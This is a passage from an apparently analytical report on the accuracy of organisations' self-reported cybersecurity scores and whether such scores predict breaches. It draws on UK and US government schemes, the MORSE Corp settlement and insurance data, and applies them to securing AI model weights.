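A cleaner comparison would be between a department's rating of its own system under GovAssure and the assessor's rating of the same system. The National Audit Office's summary does not report how many ratings the assessors changed, or in which direction. Because departments give their ratings before the assessors do, the Cabinet Office should be able to publish totals for these changes without naming any system. Those totals would be more useful for judging self-assessments than the overall finding that government security is poor.

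In GovAssure's first year, the group launched the scheme three months late, gave departments less support than planned, and was still writing the guidance while departments were using it. Some of the departments' mistakes may therefore have come from poorly explained questions.

The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (January 2026) says that GovAssure provided the first objective picture of resilience across government systems, and describes the cyber risk to the public sector as critically high.

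### American defence contractors

A US defence contractor's self-reported security score, out of a possible 110, can be far higher than the score an outside check produces. MORSE Corp reported 104 before an outside consultant put its score at −142, and it later reached a settlement with the US Justice Department. Because it ended in a legal settlement, the case is weak evidence about the typical contractor.

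The defence department's own assessments of contractors would be the best evidence of how often contractors overstate their scores. Companies that sell compliance services sometimes quote a failure rate for these assessments, but it is of little use unless the government's own count supports it. Readers would also need to know how the department chose the contractors, and whether "failing" meant missing one requirement or fifty.

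Surveys would be weaker evidence, because contractors report their own scores and nobody checks them. If contractors became less confident in their scores between surveys, that might mean that they looked harder at their systems and found problems, or that different companies answered.

The defence department's certification programme, CMMC, is supposed to replace many self-reported scores with outside checks. Its first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, relies mostly on self-assessment. The second phase is due to begin on 10 November 2026, according to the timetable in the Code of Federal Regulations. From then on, the department intends to require certification by an outside assessor for many contracts that involve controlled unclassified information. As of early October 2026, this change had not yet happened.

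The certification pass rate won't show how accurate contractors' old scores were, even after many contractors have been assessed. A contractor that reported 95 in 2025 has good reason to close its gaps before the assessor arrives, and one that expects to fail may put off the assessment. To test the old score, the assessor would have to find out which security requirements the contractor met on the day it reported that score.

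### Why the answers are wrong

An AI developer might say it reviews every account with access to its model weights when it reviews only some of them. An overstated score like this can come from misreading the question, ignorance of the organisation's own systems, optimism or deliberate inflation. It helps to know the cause, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

The person who answered may have misread the question, perhaps taking "every account" to mean every employee's account and forgetting the accounts that software uses to log in. The different rating methods in New South Wales and the unfinished guidance in Britain both allow this kind of mistake. Clearer definitions and worked examples would make it less common.

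The respondent may also not know about all the accounts. For example, the security team may review the main system without knowing that a research group has set up its own server. The National Audit Office has reported that British government departments typically lack a good understanding of their own IT. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security jobs in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, which probably made the problem worse. Explaining the question better won't help a respondent who has never heard of the server, so the developer has to look for it.

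Some self-reported scores are too high because the people giving them know the facts but judge them optimistically. For example, a head of security may know that a research server's first review is due next month, yet count it as done. FST Media quotes the New South Wales auditors' warning that an "optimistic assessment" undermines decisions about cyber risk. An assessor can prevent much of this optimism by asking for a dated record of the last review.

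The developer may also knowingly give a false answer, perhaps to win a customer. Someone outside the company then has to see evidence that the developer can't easily invent, such as the settings on the live system, because better wording and internal record-keeping won't correct a deliberately false answer.

An audit can show that an answer is wrong without showing why. The two agencies in New South Wales that reported plans they didn't have may have counted an unfinished draft, trusted a colleague who said a plan existed, or lied. The seven that left the standard wording unchanged in their attestations were perhaps just careless, but an agency that meant to mislead could have done the same.

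People who misread assessment questions should score themselves too low about as often as too high, unless the wording pushes them one way, whereas optimism and deliberate inflation only raise scores. The Audit Office of New South Wales says agencies tended to over-assess themselves, which suggests that misreading doesn't fully explain the errors.

But the audit method may have contributed to that pattern. An auditor who asks whether the evidence supports each claim will catch overstatement more easily than understatement. An agency that rated itself at level two but was really at level three could easily have produced enough evidence for level two, and the auditor might have looked no further.

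Deliberate inflation may also have been uncommon in New South Wales. The policy set no minimum level, so an agency could choose a low target and report it without breaking any rule. A contractor that needs a certain score to win work has more reason to inflate it.

### How much a claim is worth

A claim to meet a maturity level is less informative when many organisations that don't meet the level claim it anyway, or when few organisations meet it.

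Suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI developers meet a certain level of security, and that 95% of those 300 claim to meet it, as do 50% of the other 700. Then 285 developers make a true claim and 350 make a false one, so only about 45% of the 635 developers that claim the level meet it.

The general formula is:

share of claims that are true = mt ÷ (mt + (1 − m)f)

Here m is the share of developers that meet the level, t is the share of these developers that claim to meet it, and f is the share of the remaining developers that claim to meet it. The next table keeps t at 95% and varies m and f.

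| Developers that meet the level | Others that claim it anyway | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 30% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 50% | 82% |

If organisations are equally prone to overstate their security at every level, a claim to a high level deserves more doubt than a claim to a low one, because fewer organisations have reached the high level. A developer that says it meets RAND's SL2 may well be right, but its claim to SL4 would need much stronger evidence, even if the people making it were just as honest.

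Admissions of weakness are more reliable. In the first example, 365 developers don't claim the level, and 350 of them (96%) don't meet it. A customer can therefore mostly trust the low scores in a self-assessment and check only the high ones. The agencies in New South Wales reported that existing measures against 28 of their 152 most serious risks were largely or totally ineffective, and there is little reason to doubt them.

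Adding up the claims would also lead a regulator to conclude that nearly two-thirds of developers had reached the level, when fewer than a third had.

Nobody knows the real percentages for AI developers, and the audits don't supply them. All nine agencies overstated at least one requirement, but that doesn't show what share of their unmet requirements they claimed to meet. To estimate that share, f, an auditor would have to count the requirements the agencies did not meet and find out how many of those they had claimed to meet.

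### Whose scores get checked

The organisations that auditors examine may not be typical. The nine agencies in New South Wales led large groups of public bodies. A big department has more systems to lose track of than a small office, but it can also afford more security staff, so the other 95 agencies' self-ratings might have been either more or less accurate. The ratings also date from 2020, before agencies had spent most of the money the state later put into improving their security.

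In Britain, departments chose which systems to submit to GovAssure, and the scheme excluded old "legacy" systems. Departments reported using at least 228 of these in March 2024, and for 63 of them rated both the likelihood and the impact of something going wrong as high. The National Audit Office thinks legacy systems are likely to be less resilient than the systems GovAssure examined. The scheme's poor results may therefore still overstate the resilience of government systems as a whole.

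Legal cases make inaccurate scores look more common than they are, because prosecutors and whistleblowers have little interest in contractors whose scores were about right. A survey reaches only the companies willing to answer it.

AI developers differ from all of these organizations. Their engineers may understand their own systems better than a government department understands its own, which should reduce errors from ignorance. But they also set up and abandon machines quickly, which should increase those errors. It would be a mistake to apply an error rate from Sydney or London to a company that trains large models. It is safer to assume that the same kinds of error occur, and an assessor can look for each of them.

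### When the checker is wrong

Independent assessors also make mistakes, so someone has to check that they are competent. In January 2025, the US defence department's Inspector General reported that the department had developed a process for authorising the companies that carry out CMMC assessments but had not implemented it effectively. The department therefore lacked assurance that every authorised company met the requirements. Customers who accept a certificate rely on that authorisation, although the report did not establish that any contractor's certificate was wrong.

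In the invented example, suppose outside assessors examine all 635 developers that claim the level, confirming 90% of the true claims and wrongly confirming 10% of the false ones. They would confirm about 257 true claims and 35 false ones, so 88% of the confirmed claims would be true, compared with 45% of all claims before the assessment. If they wrongly confirmed 30% of the false claims instead, the figure would be 71%. Even mediocre checking is a large improvement on none, though in both cases about 28 developers that meet the level would fail the assessment.

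These figures are based on the assumption that an assessor is equally likely to catch every false claim. That assumption is too optimistic when the developer doesn't know its claim is false, because an assessor usually starts from the developer's own list of systems. If that list leaves out a machine holding a forgotten copy of the weights, the assessor may check every machine on the list, find nothing wrong and confirm the claim.

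## What makes organisations candid or guarded

A company that reviews its security only to decide what to fix has little reason to lie. If it wrongly claims to check every account that can reach its model weights, it mainly misleads itself. Answering truthfully is harder when the answer could lose the company a contract, draw a regulator's attention or turn up in a lawsuit, but the people who rely on the answer then have a reason to check it.

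Organisations can misreport their maturity even when the stakes are low. The audited agencies in New South Wales overstated their scores even though their policy set no minimum level, perhaps because people are careless with answers that nobody checks.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares four ways to govern the security of AI developers, drawing on seven American schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In the strictest option, developers of high-risk models would have to assess themselves, and the government could suspend their operations or publicise their failures. Inspectors and penetration testers would check the developers' answers, and the law would protect whistleblowers. In the loosest option, each developer would choose its own practices and cooperate with the government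 when it wanted to.

Mitch and colleagues judge that the strictest option would provide the most security but burden industry the most. They also warn that demanding requirements could deter developers from joining a voluntary scheme. They don't rate the options for candour, but the strictest one would at least check developers' answers rigorously while giving them a strong reason to shade those answers. High stakes without checks are the worst combination, and the US defence department came close to it when contractors reported their own scores.

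### Legal protection for answers given to the government

In the 1990s, a US presidential commission found that owners of critical infrastructure were reluctant to share confidential business information with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*. A 2002 law addressed this by limiting what the government and others could do with information that owners volunteered.

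The Cyber Resilience Review (CRR) relied on that law. An organisation that ran the review itself sent nothing to the government. When a government adviser led the session, CISA kept the results confidential, used the data only for anonymised analysis, and handled it as "protected critical infrastructure information" (PCII). The table draws on both the statute, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2024), and the detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024).

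| Who might want the answers | What the law allows |
|---|---|
| A journalist or rival making a public-records request | Nothing, since the information is exempt |
| Someone suing the company | No direct use in a civil case without the company's written consent, if the company submitted the information in good faith |
| A regulator | No use for unrelated regulation without consent |
| A criminal investigator | Use in an investigation or prosecution |
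| Congress, its audit office or the department's inspector general | Access |

A federal employee who knowingly discloses protected information without authorisation faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

The law protects the submission but not every fact in it. Someone suing an AI developer could still use access logs obtained through another legal route, even if the logs showed a weakness described in the submission. A company also can't avoid a compulsory report by volunteering the same information. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* excludes from protection any submission made in place of complying with a regulation.

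The legal protection applies only to information that reaches the programme's office or its delegates. If an organisation ran the CRR alone, nobody in government saw its answers, but someone suing it could ask for the report.

CISA no longer leads these sessions, but an organisation can still submit information directly to the programme. It has to mark the submission with a request for protection and certify that the information isn't normally public. The rules also restrict how drafts and copies kept by the organisation can be used in civil cases. A company that sends its report to the government might therefore make its own copy harder to use against it in court.

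An AI developer's systems might not qualify as critical infrastructure, which the law defines as systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would severely harm the country's security, economy or public health. A developer could argue that hospitals or government offices depend on its public service. That argument would be harder to make for a research cluster that holds unreleased weights, because stealing a copy doesn't stop any system from working.

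### Confidential advisers and anonymous comparisons

Companies can also hire an outside adviser who is bound by contract to keep their answers confidential. The adviser can speak to engineers separately and report what they say to the company without naming them. Engineers may then admit things they wouldn't say in front of their manager, such as having used the emergency password.

Anonymised benchmarking lets an organisation compare itself with others without publishing anyone's score. It hides individual scores better in a large group than in a small one. If two developers take part and learn that their average level is 2, the one at level 3 can work out that the other is at level 1. With five participants and an average of 2.4, a developer at level 3 can work out only that the other four levels add up to 9. Few companies train the most capable models, so a benchmark limited to them would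 protect their scores poorly.

Confidentiality plausibly helps people speak honestly, but direct evidence is scarce. A good test would compare answers from confidential and non-confidential reviews with what assessors later found on the same systems. Counting how many companies take part wouldn't be enough, since confidentiality could attract more participants without making their answers more accurate.

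### Pressure from managers, customers and thieves

Some of the pressure comes from inside the company. A head of security whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to accept a generous answer, and so does an engineer whose manager will read the notes. Humphrey warned in 1987 that such data would become less reliable once managers used it to judge people. Internal pressure can also push scores down, because a low score can help someone who wants a bigger budget.

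Customers create a similar problem. If a bank buys only from suppliers at level 3, a supplier that honestly reports level 2 loses the sale. The bank could reduce the pressure by accepting level 2 with a dated plan for improvement, but it would then have to check whether the supplier carried it out.

People may also hold back for good security reasons. An honest answer about model weights might be that a complete copy is on a particular server that 300 people can reach. An engineer who refuses to put that in a shared document may be protecting the weights from theft. The facilitator can record the details in a separate file that only a few people can read and write "withheld" in the main notes. Recording a "yes" to avoid the subject would make the score wrong.

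### What lawyers keep out of writing

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how the fear of lawsuits affects what security experts write down. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. A company may have to give other documents about its security to people who sue it. So after a cyberattack, companies often have a lawyer hire the investigators, hoping a court will treat the investigators' work as part of the legal advice.

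The researchers carried out 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They took notes instead of recording, because early discussions showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or cause them to withdraw. They then sent a summary of their findings to all the participants, who suggested a few minor changes. The researchers also coded the 23 lawyers' answers to 24 specific questions.

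All 23 lawyers said they don't always encourage investigators to write a final report on a breach. About half said they normally tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than one time in 20, because it would have to list "all the screw ups."

When investigators do write a report, lawyers often shape the wording. One lawyer told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers also worried about written recommendations, because if a report recommends nine improvements and the client makes three, a victim of a later attack can argue that one of the other six would have prevented it.

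Investigators thought that giving advice orally instead of in writing made it harder for companies to learn from attacks. Technical staff have no written recommendation to show their managers when they ask for money, and spoken advice is lost when the people who heard it leave. Many lawyers replied that spoken advice was enough, though some disagreed. Lawyers were more willing to commission a written report when the client's security had been good, so the written record makes companies' security look better than it was.

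Court decisions have added to the caution. In a 2020 case about a breach at the bank Capital One, a court refused to treat the investigators' report as privileged. One lawyer told researchers that about 75% of his cases produced written reports before that decision, and at most 25% did afterwards. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, a law firm's note, describes a wider trend of courts refusing to protect such reports. Lawfare's *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* reports that some lawyers tell investigators to keep a report from the client's own IT staff, in case sharing it makes the work look like ordinary business.

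Maturity assessments normally take place before any known breach, and Schwarcz and colleagues found less distortion at that stage. Companies can rarely keep such assessments out of a lawsuit. For example, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, which suffered a breach in 2015, failed to withhold its 2013 and 2014 technology audits because the court considered them a normal part of business. The restaurant company Arby's succeeded because it had hired a consultant solely to help its lawyer judge whether it complied with a payment card standard.

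Some lawyers interfered with assessments. One said reports were often "toned down" and that particularly negative ones never reached the client. Another had told a security firm to leave a terrible report in draft. But most people interviewed thought the fear of lawsuits rarely stopped companies from doing useful security work before a breach, because preventing one is worth much more than avoiding an awkward document. The researchers therefore proposed a new legal privilege only for work done after an incident, along with rules requiring companies to disclose evidence about the attack.

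The interviews are good evidence that some lawyers remove unwelcome material from reports. The researchers acknowledge that interviews can't show how common these practices are, and they didn't interview companies' own general counsels. The findings also don't show how often lawyers would remove such material from the report of a workshop on model weights.

### The MORSE Corp settlement

MORSE Corp, the defence contractor mentioned in the previous section, reported a score for itself that was far too high. The US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* sets out facts that the company admitted.

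| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSE reported a score of 104 out of 110 |
| July 2022 | An outside consultant told MORSE that its score was −142 |
| January 2023 | MORSE's head of security filed a whistleblower lawsuit |
| March 2023 | The government served MORSE with a subpoena about its cyber security |
| June 2023 | MORSE updated its score |
| March 2025 | The department announced a $4.6 million settlement |

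The whistleblower's job and the date of the lawsuit come from the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). The date of the announcement comes from a client note by another law firm, Crowell & Moring (*For Better or MORSE*, 2025).

Under the department's scoring rules, MORSE had reported gaps worth 6 points, while the consultant found gaps worth 252. The company also admitted it had used an outside email provider for more than four years without making sure the provider met the required standards. It had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it reported its score of 104.

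The government alleged that MORSE had claimed payment while knowing that it did not meet its contracts' requirements. According to the admitted facts, the company left its score of 104 uncorrected for about 11 months after the consultant's warning. Those facts don't explain how it arrived at that score, so it is unclear whether it invented the number or badly misjudged its systems. MORSE did not fully implement the requirements until about February 2023, so it may have been fixing its systems before reporting a new score, but the government still had the old score during that time.

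### Whether penalties improve honesty

The case suggests that penalties deter false claims, but how well they do so depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an inflated score earns a contractor an extra $1 million in profit, and exposure costs it $4.6 million. Financially, inflating the score pays if the chance of exposure is below about 22% (1 ÷ 4.6). Whistleblower rewards raise that chance by encouraging people who already know the facts to report them. MORSE's head of security received a reward of $851,000, about 18.5% of the settlement.

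The case could also discourage contractors from seeking outside reviews. According to Crowell & Moring, this was the first settlement under the False Claims Act based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its own score after an outsider found a lower one. A lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to hire a consultant, because the contractor would then have no outside finding, such as the score of −142 in this case, that it could be penalised for not reporting promptly.

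That would be risky advice. MORSE's weaknesses dated from years before the consultant's warning, and its own head of security reported the company. The False Claims Act also treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a contractor can't safely avoid finding out. The consultant's result was so damaging because of the delay that followed it. A prompt correction might not have excused the earlier claims for payment, but it would have removed that part of the case.

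A company is still tempted to avoid a review if it suspects its real score is very low and can't afford to lose its contracts. The lawyers interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues mostly thought that legal risk didn't stop companies from reviewing their security. But those interviews ended before the MORSE settlement and focused on lawsuits after breaches.

One settlement can't show which effect is stronger. The defence department could count how many contractors lowered their scores after March 2025 and ask them whether they commissioned more or fewer outside reviews. It could also give contractors a short, fixed period after a review to correct their scores, and reduce the penalty for those who do.

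An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it used a confidential review to improve its security while telling customers that it met a certain level. If the review showed that the claim was false, the developer would have to correct it, even though the review was confidential.

### Who pays the adviser

An adviser's income can influence a report in either direction. A consultant who also sells security services benefits from frightening findings. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that some assessments were covered in red warnings because the security firm wanted more work. A lawyer who softens such a report may make it more accurate.

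Consultants who want repeat business have a reason to please the person who chose them, who may be a lawyer. Investigators said they avoided describing a client's vulnerabilities for this reason. Lawyers also have a reason to stress confidentiality, because it helps them stay in charge of the response to an attack.

CISA's advisers had neither of these commercial interests, because the government paid them and the review was free. A developer that hires an adviser instead should ask who will see the first draft, who can change it, and whether the adviser hopes to sell the remedy. Agreeing in advance that another company will do any repairs removes one conflict but costs more, because the second company has to learn the systems from the beginning.

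The developer can also have the adviser send the full findings to both a board member and the manager who arranged the review. If a lawyer edits the report, the developer can keep the original under restricted access and record the changes. The lawyer may object because a court could order the developer to hand over both versions. But the board could compare them to see whether the lawyer removed an exaggeration or a real weakness.

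### Signs of a candid review

An outsider can look for signs that people spoke openly. The evidence for these signs is uneven, and most rest on professional judgement.

| Sign | Basis |
|---|---|
| Unwelcome findings remain in the final report | Interviews in which lawyers described removing or softening them |
| The report lists recommendations the company hasn't carried out | Interviews in which lawyers described keeping them out |
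| The company has corrected an earlier score downwards | Judgement, with MORSE as one contrary example |
| The notes record disagreements | Judgement, consistent with official advice to keep notes |
| People say what they don't know | Judgement |
| Operators answer as well as managers | Judgement, consistent with CISA's advice on who should attend |

Assessors have good reason to look for what a company admits it doesn't know, because the company gains little by inventing such gaps. "We have not searched for other copies of the weights" is more useful than a confident "yes", and it shows the assessor what to do next. But a company can also say "we don't know" to avoid admitting something worse, so the assessor should ask who will find out and by when.

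Interviewing operators matters because they see the exceptions to official rules. A manager may know that a rule requires two approvals, while the engineer on call knows how often people bypass it. Even perfect agreement between them isn't reassuring if they prepared their answers together.

Companies can imitate all of these signs once customers start to reward them. They can easily add a disagreement to the minutes or admit to a harmless weakness. Specific statements are riskier to fake. If a developer says that it reviewed 291 of the 300 accounts with access to the weights last month, an assessor can compare both numbers with the system's records and ask about the other nine.

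## Whether scores predict resistance to attack

An AI developer can answer every question in an assessment truthfully and still have model weights that are easy to steal. Suppose it reports that it installs every security update within seven days, and an auditor confirms this. An intruder could still exploit a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered, because no update would exist for it.

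An auditor can check whether a score is accurate by looking at what the organisation does. Testing whether scores predict resistance to attack requires following many organisations to see whether those with high scores suffer fewer successful attacks than similar ones with low scores. Insurers are well placed to do this because they ask customers about their security and later learn which of them make claims.

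### Insurance questionnaires and claims

Marsh McLennan is an insurance broker and consultancy whose customers fill in a security self-assessment with hundreds of questions. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, compares their answers with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Across all industries, 9.6% of organisations had such an event. For each question, the company calculated a "signal strength":

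signal strength = share of "no" organisations with an event ÷ share of "yes" organisations with an event

A signal strength of 2 means that organisations answering "no" were twice as likely to have an event. The table shows some of the results.

| What the organisation says it does | Signal strength | Share answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tools that enforce secure settings on its systems | 5.58 | 96% |
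| Uses special software to manage administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Runs advanced security software on individual computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Aims to fix critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The first result is mostly informative about the few organisations that answered "no". If the percentages all describe the same group, 40 out of 1,000 organisations would answer "no", and about 18 of them (45%) would have an event. Of the 960 that would answer "yes", about 78 (8%) would have one. A "no" is therefore a serious warning, but a "yes" lowers the estimated risk only from 9.6% overall to about 8%. About four in five of the organisations that had an event would have answered "yes".

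Marsh McLennan doesn't state how many organisations it studied. If it studied 500, only 20 would have answered "no" to the question about secure settings, so a few more or fewer incidents among those 20 would have changed the ratio substantially.

Some other results are odd. Fixing critical flaws quickly had a weaker link with safety than fixing less severe ones quickly. Organisations that required a second proof of identity from administrators had slightly more events than those that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. The ratio rose to 1.44 for organisations that required it in all three situations the questionnaire asked about, and Marsh McLennan concludes that the measure works only when a company applies it broadly. That is plausible, but the analysis took each question alone, so each ratio also reflects every other difference between the organisations answering "yes" and "no", such as their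 size.

The company has since repeated the work with thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), a Marsh McLennan press release, reports modest effects. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with monitoring software was associated with a further 10% reduction in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions multiply, moving from no coverage to full coverage would lower the likelihood by about 34%, equivalent to a signal strength of 1.5.

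Rehearsing what to do after a breach can't directly prevent one. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning leads companies to improve their security in other ways, but careful companies may also be more likely to plan.

Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells insurance and security advice and uses the results in its model of losses. It also has some reason to get the results right, since a poor model would misjudge its customers' losses. But it doesn't have to publish results that make its questionnaire look useless.

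### The British certificate

Cyber Essentials is a British government certification scheme with five groups of technical controls. An organisation can get the basic certificate by completing a self-assessment that someone else verifies. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

The strongest evidence in the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, comes from insurance. Organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. On the day the evaluation came out, the cyber security minister gave a newer figure of 92% in the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and said it proved that the scheme improves security. The government repeated that it had proof in a later press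 release.

Holding the policy constant strengthens the comparison, but the organisations chose whether to get certified, and the few that did could easily differ from the rest. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, had a certificate in February 2024.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose that certification has no effect on claims, and that careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year while careless ones have a 6% chance. If every certified organisation is careful but only a fifth of the others are, the certified group's claim rate is 1% and the other group's is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%. The certified group's rate is therefore 80% lower, entirely because it contains more careful organisations.

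The real effect is probably not zero, since the controls block some common attacks. However, scheme users told DSIT's evaluators that they would very likely have put the controls in place without certification, though the evaluators thought the users might be overconfident. If the users are right, the certificate mostly identifies organisations that were already careful. That would still be useful to an insurer or a customer, but it would not show that requiring more organisations to get certified would reduce claims by 80%.

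The evaluators surveyed 606 current or former users and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate. Of the users, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected. But the organisations that had never held it were similarly confident in their security, so confidence is a poor measure of protection.

DSIT also cites research by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, explain how a 2019 paper by the same team reached a similar figure. The team imagined four companies, picked 200 known vulnerabilities at random, and found that 137 could affect at least one company. The controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of those. But attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random, and the calculation assumed that companies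 install updates on time, which they don't always do.

### Ratings made from outside

Some companies rate an organisation's security by scanning its internet-facing machines for old software, poor settings and signs of infection, then combining the results into a score. The organisation answers no questions, so it can't give false answers, but the score covers only what is visible from outside.

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies that compared security measures with real incidents, 11 from industry and seven from universities. Externally visible signs of security predicted incidents fairly well. In work by Marsh and the ratings company Bitsight, Bitsight's overall score was the best predictor of insurance claims, followed by how quickly an organisation installed updates. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unfixed critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim.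 *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023), a study on Bitsight's website, also reports a strong link between good practices and a lower chance of a reported incident.

These sources also have commercial interests. Bitsight sells the ratings, and both Woods and Seymour have worked for Coalition, whose claims data appears in their review. They note that their main findings support reducing the number of exposed systems and installing updates promptly, which are difficult to sell as products. They also found that how well an organisation carries out a measure matters more than whether the measure is in place, which is a problem for questionnaires that accept only "yes" or "no".

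An organisation's size can matter far more than its security. Woods and Seymour cite a 2017 study by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues of why criminals abused some web-hosting companies' networks more than others. The number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

### Why well-defended organisations can look worse

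Large organisations tend to have more security measures but also attract more attacks, and organisations often buy protection after a breach. *SoK*, a 2021 review of cyber risk research by Woods and Böhme, shows that simple comparisons can therefore make spending more on security, or installing updates, look harmful. Once researchers account for the threat and each organisation's exposure, security does help explain who gets compromised, especially when they combine several indicators of security.

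In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to correct for these problems. They used an official Israeli survey from 2020–21 that asked companies about 20 security measures and whether they had dealt with an attack in the past 12 months. They analysed the 993 companies that knew about government security guidance issued in 2017. Six of the 20 measures were basic, such as a strong password policy and up-to-date software. The table shows the share of companies that had dealt with an attack.

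| | Fully followed the guidance | Did not fully follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic measures | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

In both columns, the companies with better protection had more attacks. Gandal and colleagues reasoned that companies following the 2017 guidance had probably adopted their measures before the period covered by the survey, so they used the guidance to separate earlier precautions from later ones. On average, companies that followed it had 15.8 measures and 42% had dealt with an attack. The others had 14.7 measures and 49% had dealt with one. If the additional measures explain the whole difference, then:

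effect of one measure = (42 − 49) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6 percentage points

After adjusting for company size, industry and internet use, the researchers estimated that each measure reduced the chance of an attack by 4.7 points. For the companies most at risk, having all six basic measures lowered the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from a reduction of about 10 points per measure to an increase of about 1 point. The method also works only if the guidance affects attacks solely through the listed measures. A company that follows government guidance may also have more alert staff, in which case the method overstates the measures' effect. The researchers were more concerned that it understated the effect, because some companies may have followed the guidance only after an attack. The survey also counted failed attacks, and only about 10% of the affected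 companies said they had suffered harm.

Another problem is that researchers can count only the incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose one company suffers ten thefts and notices 20% of them, while another suffers five and notices 80%. The first reports two thefts and the second reports four, so the second looks less safe even though it suffered half as many.

Organisations also tend to adopt several measures together, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. In an example from Woods and Seymour, 69% of ransomware victims that required a second proof of identity at log-in paid the ransom, compared with 81% of the others. A log-in check doesn't help a company restore its files, so the companies with the check were probably better prepared in general. A maturity score might reflect that general preparedness and predict incidents reasonably well, even if no single answer does. But the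 link could weaken if companies started improving their answers just to raise the score.

### From common crime to stolen weights

Most of this evidence is about common crime, and Cyber Essentials is explicitly meant to stop common attacks from the internet. The attacker that AI developers fear most is a state willing to spend years on a single target, and measures that stop common attacks may do less against it. Woods and Seymour cite research on Google accounts which found that having users approve log-ins on a personal device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones.

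Criminals who want money can usually move on to an easier victim, so a company may reduce its risk just by being harder to attack than others. That doesn't help against a state that wants the weights of one particular model.

Ransomware attacks and weight thefts also leave different records. Ransomware gangs tell their victims about the attack to demand payment, and the victims can then make an insurance claim. A developer may never notice that its weights were stolen, so an insurer could have years of claims data without any such thefts, even if several took place.

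External ratings are particularly poor at measuring how well weights are protected. A developer that moves its research cluster to an isolated network makes the weights harder to steal, but a scan of its public website may show no difference. The scan could also miss the fact that hundreds of employees have permission to copy the weights.

Researchers would ideally compare developers' scores with later thefts of model weights, but they have almost no thefts to study. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This could mean that developers' defences worked, that few capable attackers tried, or that any thefts went undetected or undisclosed. The one or two leaks that RAND counted are too few to show whether better-scoring developers are safer.

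The evidence from common crime is still relevant to the lower Security Levels. If a developer leaves critical flaws unfixed, both ordinary criminals and states can exploit them.

### What technical tests add

A developer can get evidence by testing its defences directly, without waiting for a theft. The simplest test is a check of the live system's settings. This can show that a server accepts log-ins without a second proof of identity, even if the group said otherwise in the workshop. Software can repeat many such checks every day. A correct setting shows that a measure is in place, but not that it would stop a particular attacker.

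In a penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems and try to exploit them. They may find several small faults that together let an intruder in, a combination that a reviewer checking one setting at a time could miss. The result applies only to those systems.

An attack exercise, often called red-teaming, starts with a goal instead of a list of systems. The developer might place a harmless marked file where it keeps the weights and ask a team to take it without being noticed. The team can choose its route within agreed rules, perhaps through an employee or a supplier. The exercise also shows whether the defenders detect the attack and how long they take to respond.

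Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs. Specifications for high-quality red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and auditing, and they disclose that the recommendations could increase its business. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this had influenced the findings.

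Some evidence also comes from ordinary companies. Help Net Security reports that organisations running red-team tests had better outcomes in Marsh McLennan's data. But companies that pay for such tests probably also spend more on security in general, and the comparison doesn't show whether companies that did well in the tests had fewer breaches.

### How much a failed attack shows

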